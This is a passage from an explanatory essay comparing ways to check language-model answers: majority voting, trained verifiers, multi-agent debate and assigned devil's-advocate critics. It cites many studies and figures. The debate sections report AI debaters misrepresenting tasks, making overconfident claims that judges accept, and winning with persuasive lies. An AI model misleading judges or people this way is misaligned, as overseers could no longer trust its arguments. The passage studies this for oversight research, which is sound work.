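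A model from another family can be a better checker than the model that wrote the answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine kinds of problems and calculated how much accuracy would rise if a model kept trying until a verifier accepted its answer. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a verifier in another family. Even between families, a verifier accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions resembled the solver's. A separate self-check may also add little because some models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and in 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

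Using a reviewer from a different model family doesn't necessarily improve the result. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) built a procedure in which two roles propose quotations for or against a claim. An auditor then judges what each quotation shows, without knowing which side it was meant to support, and a program works out the verdict or abstains. Every role reads the same fixed evidence. Replacing the auditor with a larger model or one from another family made no clear difference. When the procedure reached a verdict, it was right 77% to 81% of the time, and the replacements didn't make its errors more independent of those made by a single model judging the claim alone.

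Weaker models tend to make different mistakes from the best ones. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models made far more errors. The majority answer from a panel of six leading and five small models was right on 91.5% of the 400 cases, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

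The useful difference can come from another model family, as with Agarwal's outside critic, or from training one model in two ways, as with Moshkov and colleagues' proof checkers. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists ways a checker can improve even on an identical model's work. The checker can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, concentrate on a single claim, or look up a source that wasn't opened in the first attempt. For the dinner bill, looking up a source may matter more than the choice of model, because a copy of the same agent can find the cancellation by searching the inbox, and a different model can't find it from the invitation alone.

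## Refutation compared with majority voting

The compute that a falsification pass uses could instead generate more samples for a self-consistency vote. Voting needs no verifier, and a bad objection can't overturn a right answer in a vote, so a falsification pass is worth running only if it outperforms a vote that uses the same compute.

### When the majority is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model independently answers it n times, where n is odd, with probability p of being right each time. The chance that the majority is right is

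Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n answers. If a model is right 60% of the time, the majority of nine answers is right 73% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time. More answers push these figures towards 100% and 0%. The favourable half of this result is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

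With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win the vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. If its wrong answers are scattered, say over seven values at 10% each, the right answer still wins. But if 35% of its answers are the same mistake, the vote will usually pick that mistake.

A model's average score therefore doesn't show whether voting will help it. The three models below all average 60% on questions with two possible answers.

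| How the model gets 60% | One answer | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time on every question | 60% | 73% |
| Right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% on the other half | 60% | 62% |
| Always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest | 60% | 60% |

The samples in the last row all make the same errors, so voting can't correct those errors. In the middle row, voting raises the average slightly but makes the model worse on half of the questions.

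Different models share errors too, so polling them helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth using the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Nine models from seven families had a correlation of 0.39 when judging whether one sentence follows from another, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

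Majority voting can also do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so a method that always recognized the right answer among the models' answers could have scored that high.

Free-form answers are also hard to count as votes. A program has to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, and two correct proofs of a theorem may have almost no lines in common. A falsification pass avoids this problem because it judges one candidate at a time.

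### Voting on hard science questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) examines how majority voting affects answers to individual questions. Two small models without a thinking mode, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond at least 64 times. The questions are graduate-level multiple choice in biology, chemistry and physics, with wrong options written to be plausible.

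Voting over 64 answers raised Qwen's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%. But the vote was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Accuracy on a few questions rose by as much as 66 or 70 points, which made up for many smaller losses.

The 56.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose the right option gets 25% of a model's answers and a wrong one gets 55%. A single answer is right a quarter of the time by luck, while the majority vote is almost never right. Voting lowers accuracy on this question by nearly 25 points, but a single answer was already wrong 75% of the time. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions, so voting had to lower accuracy on most of those. The exceptions were questions where no sampled answer was right.

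Agreement among the samples was a poor guide to whether the most common answer was right. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. Bahuguna also tried accepting the most common of the first eight answers if they mostly agreed, and otherwise voting over 64. This saved about a third of the samples but did not improve accuracy.

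Llama's performance on this test was close to guessing, so Qwen's results are the better evidence. Attempts to include three reasoning models failed for practical reasons. But much stronger models can also be consistently wrong. Bahuguna cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90% of financial questions correctly. In 60% of their errors, the models gave the same wrong answer to at least 80% of the rewordings of the question.

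### Comparing at equal cost

Many methods look better than a single answer simply because they use more compute. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) corrected for this by counting every token a method wrote, including its criticism, and comparing the method with a majority vote that used the same number of tokens. It tested seven methods on three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two sets of mathematics problems. No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. All ten involved methods that have the model inspect its own work.

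For example, the largest model scored 66.7% on Math500 after three rounds of criticizing and rewriting its answer. With the same 2,627 tokens, it could have written about five separate answers, and taking the majority would have scored 73.0%. Reflexion, another of the methods, makes a new attempt only if the model judges that its answer needs one, which the smallest model never did.

In another test, the model wrote eight solutions and selected one as most likely to be right. Mirzaei compared this choice with the most frequent answer among the eight.

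| Size of model | School problems: model's choice | School problems: vote | Math500: model's choice | Math500: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 71.3% | 79.3% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3 billion | 84.0% | 89.3% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7 billion | 90.7% | 92.7% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

At 7 billion parameters, majority voting's lead is no longer statistically significant, so refutation might well overtake it with larger models. The smallest model struggled partly because it chose whichever solution came first about three quarters of the time. Asking the model differently may also help. *V1* (2026) has a model compare solutions in pairs, which works better than scoring each one separately on the same budget.

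Verification competes better with majority voting when the verifier is trained for the job or checks each solution many times. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, had a model write several solutions and then check each one up to 32 times, writing out its reasoning before it answered yes or no. The system reported the solution with the best average verdict. This easily beat majority voting when both used the same number of solutions, and it matched voting with a quarter as many.

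But that comparison leaves out the compute used for checking. If a check is twice as long as a solution, generating S solutions and checking each one V times takes as much compute as generating S(1 + 2V) solutions. Eight solutions checked 32 times each take as much compute as 520 unchecked ones. Once Singhi and colleagues counted the checks, verification needed far more compute than voting.

| Model and problems | Compute to match the best vote | Gain over the best vote, and compute needed |
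|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify, competition mathematics | 8 times | 3.8% for 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to verify, competition mathematics | 64 times | 5.4% for 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained, competition mathematics | 4 times | 1.7% for 64 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained, GPQA Diamond | – | 2.5% for 256 times |
| QwQ-32B (a reasoning model), untrained, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% for 16 times |
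| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify, AIME 2024 | 16 times | Nearly double the score for 256 times |

Verification eventually beats majority voting because voting stops improving as more solutions are sampled. For Llama-3.1-8B, voting levelled off at around 128 solutions, by which point the model's most common answer was clear and more samples only confirmed it. A verifier can still pick out a correct answer that appeared only once or twice. This matters most on hard problems, and verification beat voting by up to 30% on the hardest level of the competition problems.

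Even then, most of the extra compute should go into writing more solutions, because checking can't help if none of them is right. Singhi and colleagues estimated that with ten times the compute budget, the best plan is to write about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

### Certified answers against unanimous votes

These studies all make the system answer every question. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) compares voting with a verifier that is allowed to decline, as a falsification pass often is. One model answers the question, and another rewrites the answer as a chain of small steps, each justified by a source, a calculation or information in the question. Other model instances then judge the steps. If the chain passes, possibly after repairs, the system certifies the answer.

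The comparison used 100 GPQA questions and open models of 14 and 20 billion parameters. The verifier wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per question, while a single attempt at solving one took 5,284. The researchers therefore used eight attempts per question for the vote, to roughly match the verifier's token use, and counted an answer only if all eight attempts agreed.

| | Verifier | Unanimous vote of eight |
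|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per question | 44,761 | about 42,300 |
| Tokens read per question | 71,628 | about 6,400 |
| Answered | 105 of 300 attempts (35%) | 35 of 100 questions (35%) |
| Right among those answered | 92 (87.6%) | 29 (82.9%) |

Both methods are far more reliable than the solver's first answers, which were right 56.3% of the time. The verifier leads by 4.8 points, but the 95% interval runs from −8.2 to 18.5 points, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 300 attempts are three runs over the same 100 questions and the 105 certified answers cover only 47 of them.

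The match also favors the verifier, which read about eleven times as much text. A vote among 30 attempts, which used 1.57 times as many tokens in total as the verifier, answered 41 questions and got 38 right (92.7%). These figures ignore attempts that produced no usable answer. If each of those attempts counts as a disagreement, the vote was unanimous on only 21 questions and right on 19 of them (90.5%).

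The two methods declined for different reasons. The vote declined 65 questions because at least one of the eight attempts disagreed or gave no usable answer. Of the verifier's 195 uncertified attempts, 112 ended in a software failure, nearly always because an agent got stuck. The other 83 count as declines, but a decline doesn't necessarily mean that a judge found a fault. In a separate diagnostic run with a weaker set-up, 67 of the 88 attempts that finished never reached a judge, mostly because the model that rewrites the answer had produced an invalid chain.

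Unlike a vote, the verifier also produces an argument that a person can inspect. But when an outside model audited the 105 certified chains without seeing the right answers, it accepted only 71. Of the 34 it rejected, 25 had reached the right answer. No person checked the audit, so some of these rejections may be wrong.

The system sometimes accepts a rejected step after recording an extra assumption in the certificate, such as a choice of units. Certified answers with such assumptions were right 40 times out of 51, compared with 52 out of 54 for those without, so a recorded assumption is a reason to trust the answer less.

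### Combining votes and checks

A system can both count votes and check answers. Suppose it has six solutions to a problem, and a verifier has scored each one between 0 and 1.

| Answer | Scores of its solutions | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 0.8, 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A plain vote reports 12, and a system that relies only on the verifier reports 20. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and reports 15, which has both a good score and some votes. This makes one overrated solution less likely to decide the outcome.

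Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, tried this with a small verifier that outputs only a score for each solution. With 32 solutions to each problem of the 2025 AIME, majority voting was right 66.6% of the time, the solution the verifier scored highest 60.8%, and a vote weighted by the scores 68.8%. A variant that averages the scores and penalizes answers with few votes reached 69.1%. Scoring added 2% to the compute used to write the solutions, whereas writing out one check of each solution would have added more than 150%.

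Weighted voting still fails if none of the solutions is right. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the verifier while the model is writing. At each step, the model proposes a continuation. One score estimates whether the step is correct, and another estimates whether a solution that starts this way will reach the right answer. The system is more likely to accept a step with higher scores. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores. It writes five solutions this way and takes a vote.

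The second score is needed because a step can be correct but useless, for example if it only restates the problem. The method also includes some randomness because verifiers make mistakes. A search that always kept the continuations with the best correctness scores averaged 46.0% over five sets of problems, worse than a single unguided answer (47.9%). The new method reached 63.1%, compared with 56.2% for a plain vote over 25 solutions and 59.4% for a weighted vote.

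The new method and the two votes each used about 15,000 tokens per problem, but they differed in computation because the verifier has 7 billion parameters and the model that writes the solutions has 1.5 billion. Counting the verifier's work, the new method needed about 6.5 times as much computation as the plain vote, but only 15% more than the weighted vote.

### Weighing many weak verifiers

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined 33 verifiers of varying quality in a system called Weaver. A simple average lets the bad verifiers outweigh the good ones, and measuring each verifier's accuracy directly would take many questions with known answers. Weaver instead estimates accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree.

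In a simplified case, half of the candidate answers are right, and each of three verifiers is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. A and B agree on 74% of the candidates, A and C on 56%, and B and C on 58%. If their errors are independent and each is better than chance, their accuracies must be 80% for A, 90% for B and 60% for C. Weaver can then give B the most weight without knowing which candidates were right. But if two verifiers make the same mistakes, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are.

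Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge problems. Its first answer was right 68.4% of the time, and its most common answer 72.2%. Weaver picked a right answer 87.7% of the time, close to the 91.9% that a perfect verifier would have achieved. Weaver's score may be somewhat optimistic, because the paper also describes grouping questions by the share of their sampled answers that were right, which a user wouldn't know, and fitting separate weights to each group.

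On GPQA Diamond, Weaver scored 72.1% and majority voting scored 47.4%. More samples would not have closed this gap, since the vote stopped improving early. The choice of verifier seems to have mattered a great deal. When Singhi and colleagues had the same Llama model check its own answers to a sample of those questions, it gained only 2.5% over voting while using 256 times the compute.

Running all 33 verifiers takes a lot of compute, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to imitate their combined score. On GPQA Diamond, the small model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and added 0.57% to the compute used to write the answers. It was trained on other questions from the same set, so a user with a different kind of question might need to train a new model.

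### When each is worth paying for

Taking more samples for a majority vote works better than trying to refute the leading answer when answers are short and the model's mistakes vary from sample to sample. Voting is also difficult to outperform when the only available checker is the model itself. Once the same answer keeps winning the vote, more samples add almost nothing, and the remaining compute should go to checking that answer. Checking only the questions on which the samples disagree misses the errors that all the samples share.

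Lu and colleagues found that verifiers improved results most on mathematical and logical tasks. Verifiers also have less to add when most first answers are already right. On Math500, where 93% to 97% of first answers were right, the verifier that Gupta and colleagues tested raised accuracy by at most five percentage points and left 13% to 27% of attempts unanswered. Adding a trained scorer to a vote makes sense at almost any compute budget if one is available for that kind of question and takes little compute.

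All the verifiers in these comparisons worked only from the text of the question and the solution. An external check can find errors with much less effort. For example, three test cases overturned ten agents' unanimous verdict on OpenSSL.

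## Refutation compared with debate and assigned devil's advocates

Voting counts models' answers but ignores their reasons. In a debate, models read and respond to one another's reasons, so one model with the right answer could in principle persuade several with a wrong one. Researchers use "debate" for two different procedures, both of which work differently from a single critic.

| Arrangement | What happens | How a model succeeds |
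|---|---|---|
| One critic | A model looks for faults in a candidate answer | By finding a real fault or, if nobody checks its objections, by raising any plausible one |
| Judged debate | Two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one | By persuading the judge |
| Consensus debate | Several models answer, read one another's answers and answer again, then vote | By being right, although agreeing with the others is easier |

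Suppose five agents are working out how to split a dinner bill. Four divide it among everyone on the invitation list, but the fifth has found a message showing that a guest cancelled. In a judged debate, an agent defending the invitation list gains nothing by mentioning the message. In a consensus debate, the fifth agent may give up its answer because the other four agree. A critic has no answer to defend, but it may invent a fault if told to find one.

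In most of the experiments below, these incentives come only from instructions in a prompt, not from training the models to win or to agree.

### Why a falsehood might be easier to refute than to defend

An example from Irving and colleagues shows why lying could be harder than refuting a lie. Alice, a debater, says how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576, a range too large for the judge to check. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent Bob points to that half. Alice then has to split it and give a count for each part, and the two repeat these steps. After 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice's counts are all correct, Bob has no wrong count to point to.

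The judge only has to add and check a single number, but Bob has to know which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues therefore wanted to train both agents by having them debate each other many times. After training, the system could answer questions without a debate, whereas a falsification pass examines each new answer.

Debaters must also be unable to fake the evidence. In a small experiment, two agents revealed individual pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

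Many questions have no such safeguard. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that a compelling lie may win a debate about which restaurant to visit. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) adds that a debater assigned the wrong answer may sincerely believe it, and could then argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the right one. This matters for falsification passes because they mostly deal with honest mistakes. Alice's beliefs make no difference in the prime number game, where a false total always leads to a false half, but they could matter a great deal if the judge has only the debaters' arguments to go on.

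### Debating in front of a judge

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo could read the story, and one argued for the right answer while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge could not read the story but saw three rounds of arguments. A program marked which quotations appeared in the text.

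For comparison, the researchers tried "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. Both procedures had the same 900-word limit.

| What the judge had | Model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

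Debate and consultancy had the same word limit, so debate's advantage probably came from having an opponent. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Earlier debates of one or two turns had not significantly helped judges with questions from the same collection, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

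More recent evidence also suggests that a persuasive model is risky without an opponent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models tried to persuade people of true and false claims. Arguing for a true claim helped the models less than it helped human persuaders. When people had little confidence in their initial answer, the models' true and false arguments were equally persuasive.

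Khan and colleagues' result applies to judges who lack information that the debaters have. A judge model that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time without debate. A reviewer that can open the inbox should probably read it rather than rely on a debate between two models about its contents.

Debate did much worse when the judge could have assessed the evidence itself. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had models decide whether GPT-4's responses to three kinds of tasks contained a mistake. In the competitive debate, two models argued for opposite verdicts, and another instance of the first model judged. The researchers compared this with a consensus debate and a "collaborative" debate they had designed.

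The table gives F2 scores, which resemble F1 scores but give more weight to recall.

| First model (also the judge) and second model | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
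| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Competitive debate did worse than the better model alone in every comparison. The debaters often misrepresented what the task required or made overconfident claims, and the judge accepted what they said. Switching the roles of GPT-4o-mini and Llama changed the competitive score by nearly 24 points, so the result depends heavily on the judge.

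F2 exaggerates the differences somewhat because it favours reviewers that object a lot. If P is precision and R is recall, the score is

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

If 60% of the responses contained a mistake, a reviewer that objected to all of them would score 88%, higher than anything in the table. But competitive debate did miss many mistakes. On the task of deciding whether a question is answerable, going by the published scores, GPT-4o-mini alone caught 78% of the mistakes, and 64% of its objections were right. When it judged a debate with Llama, it caught only 37% of the mistakes, and 73% of its objections were right.

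Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the failures. Arguments take no effort to make, and each debater tries to win whether or not it is right, so both may say whatever sounds best. A sensible judge would then learn nothing from the debate and ignore it. This is a worst case, so it doesn't contradict Khan and colleagues' results, but it shows that competition alone doesn't guarantee an informative debate.

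The collaborative version instead instructs debaters to support their claims with quotations, which a program checks, and to list ways their own claims could be wrong. They may accept each other's good points. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini and Llama together scored 2.1 to 2.6 points higher than the better of the two alone. They also did better than a vote over repeated samples from either model with the same number of tokens. However, the models debate only if they disagree at the start, so the method can't catch a mistake that both make.

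### Talking until the models agree

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the usual form of consensus debate in 2023. Each agent answers the question, reads the other agents' answers and reasoning, and updates its answer. After a few rounds, the most common answer is selected. This final vote makes it hard to tell whether the discussion itself helped.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of discussion from the effect of voting by also taking a vote before the discussion began. They used five agents running the same model and tried nine versions of debate, which differed in length and in who could read whose answers. The table shows average accuracy over seven sets of questions.

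| Model | One agent | Best version of debate | Vote on the first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote also took less computation. It needed five answers, while a debate with two rounds of updates needs about 15 and requires the agents to read one another's answers.

For Qwen, the whole difference comes from the simple arithmetic set, where the vote was right 99% of the time before the debate and 76% after it. On the other six sets, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. For Llama, voting still leads by about two points on those six sets.

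In a mathematical model by Choi and colleagues, debate doesn't change an agent's expected accuracy. The agent gives each possible answer a weight, which rises by one each time it hears that answer. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It then hears five answers from agents like itself. On average, three of these are right, so its weights become 6 and 4, and it is still right 60% of the time. In a particular debate, it might hear four right answers and rise to 70%, or hear two and fall to 50%, but these changes average out. A majority vote on the five first answers, without any debate, would be right 68% of the time.

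This model assumes that agents can't tell good arguments from bad ones, which is what a debate is supposed to help them do. But the average accuracy of the real agents hardly changed from round to round, so the assumption seems reasonable for these small models. Debate also makes the agents' answers more alike, so a vote taken afterwards includes fewer independent opinions. This may be what happened with the arithmetic.

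To see how much better debate could be, the researchers stopped agents from changing an answer once it was right. On formal logic questions, this raised accuracy after five rounds from 50.0% to 68.3%. This method requires knowing the right answers, but in a more practical version, agents kept any answer that matched the majority. That raised the average over all seven sets from 73.3% to 76.3% for a two-round debate with Qwen, still slightly below the vote on the first answers.

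Other studies find that agents can talk one another out of right answers. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on general knowledge and in four on school mathematics. Many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, but accuracy on general knowledge fell from 40% to 28% in a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents.

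When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the others agreed with it. Telling agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers didn't reduce the changes from right to wrong. The ordinary prompt had already asked agents to examine everyone's solutions, so reminding them to aim for the truth may have added little.

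*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a newer comparison, reports more favourable results for debate. Three small models debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of the four tasks, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones. But the advantage disappeared when debate was compared with a vote over nine independent answers. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, mostly because the agents kept rereading one another's answers.

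Unlike a vote, debate can overturn a wrong majority. In the same study, groups of different models overturned 64% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 43% for groups of identical models. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate was slightly better than voting on average, with gains on some questions largely offset by losses on others. The study could identify questions where debate was unlikely to do harm, but not those where it would help.

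Debate also does better than voting on some tasks when both use the same number of calls. *MADIAVE* (2025) had GPT-4o work out product attributes that the listing didn't state directly. Two agents debating for five rounds were right 87.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a vote over ten answers. The difference was larger for home products, at 85.8% against 83.2%. The debate probably still required more computation, because debating agents have more to read.

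Overall, the results favour debate when the participants make different mistakes and are about equally capable, and when a right answer is easy to recognize once explained. With several copies of one model, voting is usually better.

### Microsoft's Dr. Challenger

A system can assign one role to oppose whatever answer is currently leading, instead of having two sides argue. Microsoft did this in a diagnostic system it presented in June 2025. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a few sentences about the patient and asks questions or orders tests to learn more. Another model with the full case file supplies the results.

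A single language model plays five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and Dr. Test-Chooser selects tests to tell them apart. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could falsify it. Dr. Stewardship objects to wasteful tests, and Dr. Checklist looks for errors such as invalid test names.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits |
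|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the five roles | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with the five roles and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 21 physicians, on the 56 newest cases | 19.9% | $2,963 |

The physicians were generalists and could not look anything up, so the comparison doesn't fairly represent how a hospital would handle such cases. For o3, the clearest benefit of the five roles was the lower cost, since the increase in accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9% was not statistically significant. Accuracy improved significantly for most of the other models.

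The study includes no run without Dr. Challenger, so that role's contribution was not measured. After reading a number of cases by hand, the researchers concluded that the system often looked for contradictory evidence and changed course, which they attributed to Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger together. In their main example, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The system asked about this directly and reached the right diagnosis for $795, while o3 alone reached a wrong one for $3,431. But Dr. Hypothesis, not Dr. Challenger, had raised the possibility of a toxin in the first round.

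A published transcript shows how hard it is to assign credit. The system first suspected IgG4-related disease, which causes inflammation and scarring in several organs, and ordered a blood test for the antibody IgG4. Dr. Challenger noted that bone involvement would point to another disease, Erdheim-Chester, but agreed to do the blood test first because it was quicker and cheaper. When the result came back normal, the system moved Erdheim-Chester to the top of its list, and a biopsy confirmed it. The blood test counted against the leading diagnosis, but Dr. Challenger hadn't proposed it. The normal result also wasn't in the original case. The model supplying the results had made it up to fit the rest of the file, which included the correct diagnosis.

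Every patient in the 304 cases was ill, so the study couldn't measure how often the system would order unnecessary tests for healthy people. A role that always looks for another explanation could easily lead to more of these tests.

### Medical studies that remove the critic

Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, come closer to measuring what a critic adds. Their agent interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. They added a second agent to criticize its list of possible diagnoses. Accuracy was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it. The difference is about seven of the 551 cases, too few to show that the critic did harm, but there is no sign of an overall benefit. Pneumonia, the disease on which all the models did worst, was a partial exception.

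Repeating the whole diagnosis was more useful. The researchers ran the agent five times on each case and measured how consistent its diagnoses were. In the most consistent half of the cases, 98.9% of diagnoses were correct. A hospital could let the agent handle those cases and send the rest to a doctor.

Other studies report larger effects from somewhat different procedures. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), agents change details of a case to see how the likely diagnosis shifts. Removing this step lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 23.3%, but the test had only 30 cases, so the drop was from 13 correct diagnoses to 7. The step is also more like the advice to change one feature of a number triple than like a devil's advocate.

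A critic's usefulness also depends on what it can examine. *Dialectic-Med* (2026) concludes from its tests on medical images that an opponent working only from text is inadequate. An objection such as "this shadow may not be a tumour" is much more useful when the critic can look at the scan again.

### Role-played and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued for decades that people respond differently to a devil's advocate than to someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Participants discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive, and each learned that two others shared their preference for a low amount. In some groups, a third person argued for a high amount. Participants believed either that this person really held that opinion or that the experimenter had asked the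 person to play devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted the arguments so that they were identical in both cases.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more support for their original view, while sincere dissent led people to consider other possibilities. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it helped to know what the devil's advocate really thought. In some groups, this person's real opinion matched the assigned position, in others it didn't, and in others it was unknown. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of devil's advocate.

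In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that you can't really argue with somebody who is pretending. A role-player will keep objecting rather than answer your points or change their mind, as a sincere opponent might. You may then feel you have considered the other side without having had to defend your view.

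These experiments measured how an objection affected the people who heard it, not whether the objection was right. If a program crashes on an input that a critic suggested, the critic's sincerity makes no difference. Sincerity is more likely to matter when another model or a user has to decide how seriously to take an objection that nobody can test. Researchers could copy Nemeth's design by giving a model the same objection twice, labelled once as a reviewer's own conclusion and once as an argument the reviewer was assigned to make.

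It is unclear what it would mean for a model to disagree sincerely, but in practice its dissent could count as sincere if it reaches the same conclusion when nobody has told it which side to take. One could test this by giving the question to several fresh sessions without showing them the candidate answer. If most of them reach a different answer, the disagreement doesn't come from the instructions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* takes a similar approach by establishing the models' views before the debate and asking which side they would prefer to defend.

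Chen and colleagues' experiment gives some indirect support for this. Competitive debate worked better when the two models debated only the cases on which they initially disagreed, which gave them a real difference to argue about. But part of the improvement probably came from skipping the cases where they agreed, since debate could only spoil a verdict that both models had got right.

Debate that relies on sincere dissent can fail too, because models often share errors, and the debate won't start if they all make the same mistake. An assigned critic at least has to look for a problem. It can be required to look but left free to decide whether the answer is wrong, as Oh and colleagues' agents are. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), a devil's advocate has to challenge every proposed diagnosis, but it votes to keep the diagnosis unless it can give a specific reason from the patient's notes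 to remove it.

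## Whether a pass catches errors or only adds caution

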